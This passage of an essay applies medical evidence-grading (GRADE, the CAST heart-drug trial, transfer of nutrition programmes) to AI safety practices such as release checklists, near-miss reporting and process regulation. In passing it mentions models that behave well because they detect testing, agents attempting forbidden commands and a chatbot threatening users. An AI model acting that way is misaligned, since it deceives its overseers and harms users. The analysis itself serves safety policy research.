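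Harms can be easier to establish than benefits. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 1.64 per 1,000 went into hospital with bleeding within 30 days and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. The researchers needed no comparison group, because people who haven't had the procedure very rarely have either problem in any given month. The direct burdens of a safety practice can be measured the same way. A developer can learn from its timesheets how many hours an audit takes, because those hours would be zero without the audit, but it can't learn from them how many incidents the audit prevented. So people will usually know the burdens of an AI safety practice better than its benefits, even if the benefits are larger.

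### From certainty to a recommendation

Once it has rated the evidence, the panel decides separately whether to recommend the intervention and how firmly. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) defines a strong recommendation as one where the panel believes that all or almost all informed people would make the same choice. Its example is folate for pregnant women, which costs little, has no proven side effects and has good evidence that it prevents serious birth defects. A weak recommendation, which many panels prefer to call conditional, means that most informed people would agree but a substantial number would not. For example, many women with early breast cancer accept chemotherapy, while others feel that a small improvement in their chance of survival isn't worth the side effects.

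The certainty of the evidence is only one consideration in deciding how strong a recommendation should be. A companion article by Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013) adds the balance between good and bad effects, what patients value and how much their values differ, and cost. But Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, the most recent statement of the method, says that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. If it is low, the recommendation should be conditional "under all but special circumstances".

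Under GRADE, officials can turn a strong recommendation into policy in most situations, but a weak one calls for substantial debate with the people affected. Officials also shouldn't normally use a weak recommendation to judge the quality of anyone's work, because reasonable people may do things differently. Illinois's audit requirement has the force of a strong recommendation, since every large developer must comply. By GRADE's standards, it would need moderate evidence or a good argument that it is a special case. California requires no such audit, and that difference would be quite normal if the practice deserves only a weak recommendation.

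Hormone replacement therapy is the standard example of a recommendation that was stronger than its evidence. In the 1990s, weak observational evidence suggested that it substantially reduced the risk of heart disease in women after menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased the risk of breast cancer. Doctors took panels' advice as a strong recommendation, and many enthusiastically encouraged their patients to take the hormones. Randomised trials later showed that the hormones did not reduce the risk of heart disease, at least for women well past menopause, and that they did increase the risk of breast cancer. Andrews and colleagues think that a weak recommendation would have been right, perhaps even a weak one against the treatment. Women who didn't mind the risk could still have taken the hormones, and others would have known enough to refuse.

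### Grading a release checklist

Suppose a frontier developer wants a short checklist for its team to read out before releasing a new model to the public. The team confirms that testers have finished looking for dangerous abilities, that the safeguards are on, and that the security staff have no open objections. Anyone in the room can stop the release. The company has no studies of such checklists at AI developers, so it looks at the best evidence for a similar routine in medicine, the central-line bundle.

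The evidence for the bundle starts with a high rating because Marsteller and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial. Even for infections in intensive care, a cautious panel would probably lower the rating by one level, because the trial was small and not fully independent and the English programme had added little. Moderate seems fair, though a more generous panel might discount the English result, since the procedures were already policy there, and keep the rating at high.

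Indirect evidence lowers the certainty rating further. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) tell panels to compare the studies with each part of their own question, and to lower the rating more when the effect is more likely to differ.

The population changes from nurses and doctors to engineers and managers. Panels usually ignore differences in age or background between patients, because treatments seldom work very differently across such groups. A change of profession is a bigger difference, but engineers also forget things, so a panel might ignore it if it were the only mismatch.

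A release checklist differs from the bundle more than the bundle's success might suggest. The bundle's main steps had evidence of their own, so its checklist only had to get people to follow them. Nobody has such evidence for the steps on a release checklist. If a model behaves well because it can tell that it is being tested, ticking off the test does nothing for safety.

The bundle helped most where staff had not yet adopted the procedures. A developer with a published safety framework may already do much of what is on the list, which would make it more like the English hospitals than the American ones.

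The outcomes measured may not match either. Among such mismatches, Guyatt and colleagues worry most about studies that measure a substitute for the outcome people care about. Hospitals could count infections within weeks, but the serious incidents that matter to a developer are rare, so the developer would be tempted to count completed checklists or postponed releases instead.

Together, these mismatches justify lowering the rating two levels, from moderate to very low, though a lenient panel might lower it only one, to low. The surgical checklist looks more like a release checklist, because teams read it aloud at a decision point. But the largest study of it found almost no effect, so using it instead would not improve the rating.

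A rating of very low means that the true effect could be very different from the one in the hospital trial, or even zero, but not that the checklist is useless. Guyatt and colleagues argue that even very uncertain indirect evidence is better than none, and that panels which say they rely on expert opinion are mostly relying on indirect evidence without saying so. AI specialists who expect audits to work because they have seen them in finance are probably doing the same. A release checklist takes perhaps an hour and is unlikely to do much harm, so the panel could reasonably make a conditional recommendation in its favour, but not tell every developer to use one.

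The checklist's evidence rating might not last. During the covid-19 pandemic, randomised trials showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths, and WHO recommended them. After the omicron variant spread, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies no longer neutralised the virus well. WHO's panel decided that the original trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. A trial of a release checklist with this year's AI models could go out of date in the same way.

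### The five exceptions

Panels may sometimes make a strong recommendation when the evidence has low or very low certainty. Andrews and colleagues describe five such situations. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) points out that only two of them favour an intervention, while the other three lead to advice against one.

| Situation | What the panel knows | Strong advice | Medical example |
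|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening danger | Weak evidence that a treatment helps patients who may otherwise die | Use it | Amphotericin, a toxic drug, for a fungal infection that has spread through the body |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Weak evidence of benefit, good evidence of harm or very high cost | Don't use it | Whole-body scans to look for cancer |
| Two options that seem equally good, one clearly safer or cheaper | Weak evidence that they work equally well, good evidence that one does less harm or costs less | Use the safer or cheaper one | Antibiotics instead of radiation or stomach surgery for an early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria |
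| Two equally good options, one possibly more harmful | Good evidence that they work equally well, weak evidence that one does more harm | Avoid the riskier one | Avoiding ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, in pregnancy |
| Possible catastrophe | Usually good evidence of a modest benefit, weak evidence that the treatment could do catastrophic harm | Don't use it | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

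The reasoning behind all five is that the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. If amphotericin turns out to save nobody, some very sick patients will have suffered bad side effects for nothing, whereas patients would have died if the panel had advised against a drug that worked. MAGICapp's guide for panels, *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, also requires that side effects not be prohibitive and that the extra cost be small relative to the possible benefit. WHO had only very weak evidence when it strongly recommended oseltamivir for patients with avian influenza, but the disease was severe, there was no effective alternative and treating occasional cases didn't cost much.

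### How often panels stretch the exceptions

Guideline panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence, though this is described as an exception. Alexander found that 160 of the 289 strong recommendations (55%) in 43 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. About nine in ten of those favoured an intervention. Chong and colleagues found a higher proportion in eight Irish national guidelines, where 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) were based on low-certainty evidence, very low-certainty evidence or no studies. They also cite 47% for the Infectious Diseases Society of America and 12% for UpToDate, an electronic textbook for doctors.

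Some of these recommendations may be legitimate. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) examined American guidelines on heart disease and cancer to see how many fit one of the five situations. Only 26 of the 232 strong recommendations based on weak evidence did so in cardiology, and 40 of the 122 in oncology. Panels departed from the guidance more often when they labelled their advice as expert consensus. In cardiology, 113 of the 115 strong recommendations based on consensus and weak evidence were to do something rather than to avoid it. Most of the five situations are reasons not to act, so this imbalance is suspicious.

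The Irish results were more favourable. Chong and colleagues could match roughly seven in ten of the recommendations to an exception, mostly the life-threatening one, although no guideline had mentioned the exceptions. Half of those guidelines dealt with emergencies, which probably explains much of the difference. Reviewers have to judge what fits, and Guyatt, who helped develop GRADE, was also an author of the American study and supervised Alexander's thesis. The Irish study came from a separate group and also found that panels often gave strong advice on weak evidence.

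Alexander interviewed WHO panel members to find out why. Some doubted that conditional recommendations had any value. Others mentioned politics, funding, long-standing practice, or their own confidence in a benefit that the formal rating didn't support. Methodologists who had worked with the panels also blamed conflicts of interest. Panels that write standards for AI developers will face most of these pressures too, and the worry that companies will ignore optional advice is reasonable. But a strong recommendation can also discourage the research that would show whether the practice works, and Alexander warns that it may entrench practices that turn out to be harmful.

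### Whether an exception fits an AI developer

A general appeal to catastrophe doesn't meet the condition for the life-threatening exception, even though the worst outcomes people fear from AI include mass deaths. When a patient has a spreading fungal infection, the panel knows the disease and the high risk of dying from it, and is unsure only about the treatment. With frontier AI, specialists also disagree about the danger.

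The exception fits better when the danger is specific. If a developer's own tests showed that a new model could give expert help with a biological weapon, there would be a strong case for safeguards against that danger, such as blocking the relevant answers and protecting the model's weights from theft, even if nobody had proved how well they work. That case would not extend to a yearly audit or a safety-culture survey, which are far removed from the danger. The developer also has an option that the patient lacks, which is not to release the model.

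The exception for possible catastrophes supports that option. It applies to a treatment that might do terrible harm, which here is the release of the model, not the safety practice. Similarly, American hormone specialists strongly advised against testosterone for men with prostate cancer, and for men with a suspicious examination or blood test until doctors had looked into it. Everyone else could still have the treatment. A capability threshold works the same way, since a warning sign triggers a halt until someone has checked. This is a good argument for having thresholds, though it doesn't show that developers will measure the right abilities or obey their own rules.

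Under the exception for uncertain benefit and certain harm, a panel might strongly advise against a safety programme that kept much of a company's safety staff busy with little evidence that it prevented anything. Panels should apply this exception carefully to AI, because the burdens of a practice are much easier to document than its benefits. If they treated every documented burden as a certain harm, they would reject almost any new practice that took a lot of staff time or money.

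When two versions of a practice seem equally useful and one is clearly less of a burden, the panel can firmly recommend the lighter one. This might apply to a short and a long checklist, or to two incident reporting forms. The remaining exception requires good evidence that two options work equally well, and no AI safety practice has such evidence.

So most of the eight practices would get a conditional recommendation at best. An important objection is that GRADE is mainly designed for patient care. Conditional advice leaves the choice to the patient, who bears both the disease and the side effects. A developer that declines a safety practice saves the cost, while much of the added risk falls on other people. Andrews and colleagues partly allow for this by letting panels take the viewpoint of society as a whole, as some do when they give weight to stopping the spread of influenza. The risk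 to others is a good reason to let a public body make the choice instead of the company, but the public body would still be choosing on low-certainty evidence.

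## When is a plausible mechanism enough?

When there are no good trials of a safety practice, people who recommend it to frontier developers usually describe its mechanism, the steps by which it should reduce harm. For example, an outside auditor might find a weakness that the company then fixes, preventing an accident. GRADE has no separate level for such arguments, but some of them are good. A mechanism is enough when each step has evidence behind it, no step is missing, and nobody can see a serious way for the practice to backfire. Few organisational practices meet that standard, and one that meets it at an airline may not meet it at an AI developer.

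### The heart drugs that did their job

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, in which one of the heart's main chambers contracts before it has filled. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. Large studies linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them widely, believing this would save lives.

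The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 and tested that belief. The investigators chose heart-attack patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. So they already knew that the first part of the mechanism worked in these patients.

In April 1989 researchers stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Leefmann's *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021) reproduces the figures from that point. Of 730 patients on the drugs, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular rhythms, but there were 33 of these on the drugs and 9 on placebo. In the final count, according to Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on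 the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo died over an average of ten months, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated.

Doctors had good evidence that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and that extra heartbeats were associated with sudden death, but not that suppressing them would prevent the deaths. They also didn't know what else the drugs were doing to the heart.

Leefmann recounts the research of Bennett Holman, a philosopher who has studied how the drugs reached the market. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed to have them suppressed. But America's drug regulator and the manufacturers held a conference to settle what evidence a new drug would need. The conference's leader, who had support from several of the companies, repeatedly blocked discussion of whether suppressing the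 beats saved lives. The regulator then accepted suppression as sufficient evidence. If Holman is right, the medical profession's confidence in the mechanism came partly from marketing.

Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, conclude that doctors should have examined the evidence for the mechanism more closely. They distinguish evidence of a mechanism from a "just-so story", a persuasive account that nobody has checked. Closer examination would have shown that the last step was missing, but probably not that the drugs were lethal, which took a trial to discover.

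Even advice that costs nothing can do great harm. Doctors once told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable cot deaths.

### What philosophers ask of a mechanism

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2010) point out that good trials are sometimes unavailable, impractical, unethical or unnecessary, so people sometimes have to consider other kinds of evidence. In *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning*, they accept an argument from mechanism as evidence that a treatment works if the chain of inference has no known gaps and the argument allows for complexity.

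*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) explains the two conditions in more detail. First, researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to an outcome patients care about, and must know how each one behaves when someone intervenes. Second, they must take into account that most of these mechanisms work only some of the time and can affect each other. This matters because the body often responds in unexpected ways. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the medical condition they treat.

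His example of an argument that passes is the case for radiotherapy to treat a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. There was strong evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and reducing an obstruction of the airway makes breathing easier. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that patients breathed better. Howick wonders whether that trial was ethical. The heart drugs would have failed his first condition, because nobody had established that fewer extra heartbeats meant fewer deaths.

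In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter rule. They argued that to establish that one thing causes another, scientists need both a correlation and a mechanism that could produce it. A correlation alone may be spurious, as when regions with more storks have more births even though storks don't cause births. And a real mechanism may still make no difference overall, because something else cancels out its effect.

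Howick objects that medicine has often used effective treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In the 19th century Ignaz Semmelweis found that antiseptic procedures reduced deaths from fever after childbirth, but his colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because there was no germ theory yet to explain it. Many more mothers might have lived if doctors had accepted the difference in death rates without an explanation.

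Williamson replied that Howick had misunderstood him, since a good trial can itself show that some mechanism exists even if nobody knows its details. Howick thinks this is circular because it assumes that every real effect has a mechanism. In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. Parkkinen and colleagues, who share Williamson's approach, accept that several large, well-run studies with consistently big effects can establish a cause even when the details of the mechanism are unknown. They add that this is rare, and that evidence from mechanistic studies alone isn't normally enough to justify a policy.

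The thesis is now called Evidential Pluralism, and its supporters apply it to public policy and law as well as medicine. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) defends it against the charge that it lets weak evidence in. Miriam Solomon, one of the critics the paper discusses, says that accounts of mechanisms give an illusion of completeness because people don't notice the steps missing from a good story. Others point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that American regulators approved largely on mechanistic evidence and that its maker later abandoned. Jones and colleagues reply that their method requires both kinds of evidence, which makes it harder to claim that something works.

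Under the Russo–Williamson standard, nobody could establish today that audits prevent AI catastrophes, since there are too few catastrophes and companies to show a correlation. But the standard concerns what people can claim to know, and a government may have to act before it knows. Under Howick's standard, a mechanism could be enough without a trial, but only if its causal chain has about as few gaps as the one for goitres.

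For a few precautions at AI developers, a plausible mechanism is almost enough. For example, a developer might disconnect an AI agent from the internet before testing its hacking skills. If the connection is cut, the agent can't break into another company's servers from the test environment, and engineers can check that it is. The argument for a yearly audit has many more steps, and most of them depend on what people decide to do.

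### Why a practice that worked there may fail here

Suppose a practice has passed a good trial in another industry. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, argue that a past success doesn't tell policymakers enough. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013), a blog post about their book on the subject, quotes their view that a policy that worked elsewhere was one factor in a causal principle that holds there. Before copying the policy, a government needs to know that it is also part of a causal principle that holds in its own setting.

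Cartwright and Hardie borrow the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Handing out food, for example, makes a child better nourished only if the child eats it and the family doesn't cut back on the child's other meals. These extra conditions are support factors. Together with the food they are sufficient, although children can also become better nourished in other ways.

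Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, retell Cartwright's main example, a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The programme gave mothers and young children extra food, health care and advice, and weighed the children every month. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months, and a second phase brought a 44% fall over five years. Bangladesh then set up a similar programme, but independent reviewers found little reason to think it had any effect.

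Children in the two places probably did not differ much biologically, but their households did. Bangladeshi families often gave the extra food to other members or used it to replace the child's usual food. The programme taught mothers about nutrition, but men did the shopping in rural areas, and in many homes the mother-in-law was in charge of the women's work. Asking how food got from the programme to the child would have revealed most of these differences.

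A practice can also fail when it moves within a single industry. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing persuaded regulators to accept a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner by pointing to the subsystem's good performance on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

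Howick and colleagues warn that finding and supplying the missing support factors can also go wrong. If officials in Bangladesh had given food straight to mothers and kept it away from husbands and mothers-in-law, the relatives might have resented it and become abusive. They also raise a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in a new place, researchers have to study the new place, and by then they hardly need the original study.

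This is less of a problem for safety practices than for drugs. A developer can see within months whether staff file reports and managers act on them, even though the accidents it wants to prevent are too rare to count. It can check the mechanism's early steps itself and use evidence from other industries for the later ones.

Knowing the mechanism is often most useful as a warning. Trials of benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, included adults up to 65, and the drug later killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks it down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors could have expected trouble. People can also apply bad results too broadly. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guidelines extended the CAST warnings to related drugs and to patients with other heart diseases without any relevant data. Similarly,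 a practice that failed in hospitals might still work at an AI developer.

### Near-miss reporting as a chain

For a near-miss scheme to prevent an accident, five things have to happen:

1. Staff notice the near miss.
2. They report it.
3. Someone analyses the report correctly.
4. The developer changes something.
5. The change prevents a later accident.

Suppose that each of the five links holds 80% of the time, which would be a good result for most organisations. The whole chain then holds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If one link holds only half the time, the figure falls to about 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a mechanism can sound convincing at every step and still fail most of the time. Improving the weak link would help most, since raising it from 50% to 80% would add about 12 percentage points, while raising one of the others from 80% to 95% would add only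 about 4.

Multiplying the figures assumes that the links are independent, so that whether one holds doesn't affect the chance that another does. In real organisations, this assumption fails in several ways.

Good management tends to strengthen every link at once. Suppose each link holds 95% of the time at the half of developers that take safety seriously and 65% of the time at the other half. The average for each link is still 80%, but the whole chain holds 77% of the time in the first group and 12% in the second, or about 44% overall. So the simple calculation can be too pessimistic for the industry as a whole and far too optimistic for the companies that most need the scheme.

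One link can also weaken another. A campaign that doubles the number of reports may overwhelm the people who analyse them. If staff see that nothing changes after they report, they will stop reporting, so a failure at the fourth link weakens the second. Staff may also notice mainly simple problems, which are easy to analyse and fix but don't lead to disasters. A company could then do well on every link it measures and still miss the dangerous ones.

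A serious accident may follow several near misses, and the reporting scheme needs to catch only one of them. If it had a 33% chance of catching each of three near misses, it would catch at least one about 70% of the time. But this assumes the chances are independent. If nobody thinks of a certain kind of event as a near miss, every event of that kind will go unreported.

Kroll and colleagues describe the same mistake in calculating accident risks. Organisations often multiply the failure probabilities of individual parts, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would fail together once in 10,000 times if they were independent. But if both fail for the same reason, such as a rushed schedule that makes staff skip them, they may fail together about once in 100 times.

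The share of the risk that the practice removes, *r*, is smaller than the result of the chain, because some accidents have no near misses and some problems would have come to light without a scheme. If the chain comes to 33% and half of all serious accidents give a warning that staff could report, the scheme removes at most about a sixth of the risk.

### Which links break at an AI developer

AI developers differ from airlines in ways that affect some of the five links more than others.

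Problems are harder to notice if a model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested, because staff may see a clean test and miss worrying behaviour. It can also be unclear what counts as an incident, such as whether an agent that tries a forbidden command and fails has had a near miss. But developers can record almost everything an agent does, so software can look for suspicious events that no employee saw.

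Reporting practices probably change least when they move from medicine and aviation to AI. Engineers fear blame and embarrassment as nurses and pilots do, so the same protections should help. Kroll and colleagues argue that older lessons still apply to AI, even though it is new. They say that conditions that preceded past disasters, such as constant rush and a culture of "no bad news", are already widespread in information technology. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from its rubber seals, but that knowledge didn't lead to action in time.

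Analyzing incidents is much harder for frontier AI developers than for airline investigators, who can compare a report with decades of accidents and usually know how the parts of a plane work. Frontier developers have no long accident record, and they often can't explain why a model did what it did. The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s, shows the danger of trusting a new system too much. Operators and regulators discounted the early incidents. But AI developers can often run a model again in a similar situation to see how frequently a problem recurs.

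Whether a developer acts on the analysis depends mostly on its incentives. An AI company can change software or restrict an agent's permissions within days, while an airline may need years to refit its planes. But a company has a lot to lose from a fix that delays a release when competitors are close behind, and Kroll and colleagues note that companies often see safety work as slowing them down.

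The last link may weaken most, because developers often replace a model within months. If they respond to a near miss by training that behaviour out of the current model, the next model may fail in a different way. Changes should last longer in slower-moving parts of the company, such as the rules on who may give an agent access to passwords or who must approve a test on a live network. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction for audits, suggesting periodic in-depth reviews of governance and safety culture, and continuous monitoring of things that change quickly.

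Deliberate misuse weakens this link further. Brundage and colleagues list it among the four kinds of risk that auditors should examine, alongside unintended behaviour, weak security and wider social harms. Unlike bad weather, a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will look for a way around a new safety procedure, so a fix that stops one method may only lead attackers to try another. Bank fraud prevention and airport security may be better comparisons for these risks, because staff there also face opponents who adapt.

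Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI developer has a 60% chance of noticing a near miss, 80% of reporting it, 50% of analysing it correctly, 80% of making a change and 50% of preventing a later accident with that change. All five steps would succeed about 10% of the time, less than a third of the original figure. Someone who expects automatic monitoring to make noticing easy could raise the first probability to 90%, which gives about 14%. Neither figure is a forecast, but they suggest that better analysis and longer-lasting fixes would help more than another campaign to encourage reporting.

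### Can a company install a safety culture?

An objection to this link-by-link approach is that practices work only as part of a whole. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety is an emergent property of how people, machines, incentives and rules interact, so accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers intended. They therefore doubt that isolated practices can make AI safe. On this view, a company can't simply copy the nuclear industry's safety culture. It could easily copy a reporting form, but people use the form because they trust their managers, and that trust may have taken twenty years to build.

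This is a good objection to safety-culture programmes that consist mainly of surveys, training and speeches by executives. It also explains why a successful practice can disappoint when another organisation copies only the visible part, as may have happened in many of the English units that joined Matching Michigan.

A company can install some parts of a safety culture directly. Kroll and colleagues list several, including senior safety jobs, traceable decisions, reviews after near misses, and incentives for "curmudgeons", the people who always find something wrong with a plan. A developer could, within a week, give its safety chief the power to delay a release. Whether the chief dares to use that power depends partly on culture, but even a brave chief who lacks it can only object to the release.

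A near-miss scheme depends more on trust than a release checklist or an outside inspection does. California's inspectors and Michigan's nurses could enforce the rules themselves, but a manager can't force people to report events that only they have seen.

A reporting scheme can also build trust. If the first few reports lead to visible changes and nobody gets into trouble, other employees have a reason to send theirs. If the company punishes the first person who reports something embarrassing, the scheme will probably be useless for years, however well such schemes have worked in aviation.

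## Is missing evidence a reason to wait or a reason to act?

Governments can't wait twenty years for AI developers to build up trust, so they have to decide now which practices to require, with little evidence about the dangers and less about the remedies. Some people think governments should wait until they know more, and others think the lack of evidence is a reason to act quickly. They disagree mostly about whether AI is dangerous. An unproven danger can justify a precaution, but it doesn't show which precaution works, and the precaution may have dangers of its own.

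### The case for holding back

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers to write and follow safety plans. He said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The same month, 17 academics made a more careful version of this argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They accept that much riskier models may arrive soon, but argue that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because a major law aimed at a poorly understood risk may do more harm than good. They want researchers to study marginal risk, which is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

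They don't define "highly committal". A ban on releasing a model surely qualifies and a registration form surely doesn't, but a compulsory yearly audit could be classified either way.

Bommasani and his co-authors have consistently called for some action. In 2024 they suggested a register of the most capable models and a system for reporting harm, and they asked experts to agree in advance on which policy should follow which discovery. By July 2025 they were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from lawsuits. They also wanted lawmakers to favour measures that already have good evidence behind them, such as making ordinary software harder to attack, which would be worth doing even if AI added no danger.

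Others would require more evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. That would be sensible for scams, which happen all the time, but it works badly for catastrophes because the clearest evidence would come only after one had happened.

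A government that waits for experts to agree also needs a way to know when they have. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds several processes that produce evidence about AI and a few that summarise it, but no established process for forming a scientific consensus on policy. He wants NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to take on this role, drawing on lessons from the UN's climate panel. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI, but it does not yet have a record like the climate panel's.

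### Rules about what developers do and how they do it

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that the existing evidence gives a distorted picture. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot became aggressive and threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 academics had ties to AI businesses that their article didn't mention. (When the group restated its case in 2025, it included a list of such ties.)

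Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more evidence, but Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. Governments have also overreacted. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it to hide their messages. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

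Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to delay a substantive rule. But they argue that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules, because these make companies look for risks and write down what they find.

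They propose 15 objectives, which fall into four groups:

- Institutions (one objective): a government institute studies AI risks, tests systems and collects good practice.
- Documentation (nine): developers register their frontier models, describe what each is for, assess its risks, get an independent assessment and plan how to reduce the risks. They monitor the model after release, and they document their security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures.
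- Accountability (two): the authorities get the full documents and the public gets a redacted copy, and courts may compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- Risk-mitigation practices (three): developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers.

By the paper's count, the European Union fully met nine of these objectives as of February 2025, and the American federal government met one, the creation of an institute. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover several more.

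Casper and colleagues expect process rules to place little burden on developers. They say these rules are generally far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that the big companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on their list of proposals, such as risk assessments. If a registration rule went wrong, the worst result would be that some companies did more paperwork than the regulator intended, which they call practically negligible compared with the risks of AI.

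That comparison is the weak point, because a small cost is negligible beside a large danger only if the practice removes some of the danger. In terms of the earlier formula, they compare the cost of a practice with *p* × *L*, the whole expected harm, when they should compare it with *p* × *L* × *r*, the part that the practice prevents. They also give no measurements of the staff time involved. If developers already do most of these things, a law requiring them will add little cost but also little safety. Its main benefit would be to stop companies from dropping a practice when it becomes inconvenient. That matters, since Anthropic loosened its own commitments in 2026.

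A better argument for process rules is that they can be useful without directly preventing accidents. If a regulator learns something new from a reporting rule, lawmakers can use the information to write better rules later. The rule's supporters therefore don't have to show that incident reports prevent catastrophes, only that companies will file honest reports and that someone will learn from them. A government could check both within a year or two.

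By this standard, the case for adopting incident reporting, audits and embedded evaluators is stronger than the case for a safety-culture programme, which may improve a company but gives outsiders almost no information. A safety case or a hazard analysis produces useful information if somebody outside the company reads it. Capability thresholds combine a process rule, which is to write the thresholds down, with a substantive rule, which is to hold back a model that crosses one.

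Casper and colleagues also expect documents to change how companies behave. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down safety worries, because an opponent could use them in court. If every developer had to keep records and a court could compare them, careless companies would stand out, so each would have a reason to do at least as well as its rivals. This is plausible, but a company might respond by writing bland documents or by not running a test that would produce an alarming result.

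### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, warned that early measures could turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". A measure is unnecessary if the danger was never real, and ineffective if the danger was real but the measure didn't reduce it.

Some people want to wait for evidence because the safety measures may be unnecessary, others because the measures may not work. The incidents of 2026 have weakened the first argument but hardly affect the second.

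Waiting is also risky, because a danger may grow faster than a government can respond. *Transformer*, a newsletter about AI, argued during the debate over SB 1047 that if lawmakers wait until a model has a dangerous ability and then need another two years to pass a law, the law may come too late. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies acted without proof of danger in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

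After his veto, Newsom asked for expert advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report takes a wider view of evidence than the veto did. Lawmakers can use simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. For example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do terrible damage. The report also recommends that governments pass rules that generate evidence, such as incident reporting, and suggests clear legal protection for whistleblowers and outside testers.

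The California experts stress that early choices tend to last. The internet's designers made technical decisions that persisted long after people discovered the security problems they caused. The experts treat this as a reason to build safety in early, but it's also a reason to be careful about which safety practices go in first. If a poor reporting form becomes the standard in 2027, developers may still be using it ten years later.

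### People who distrust precaution

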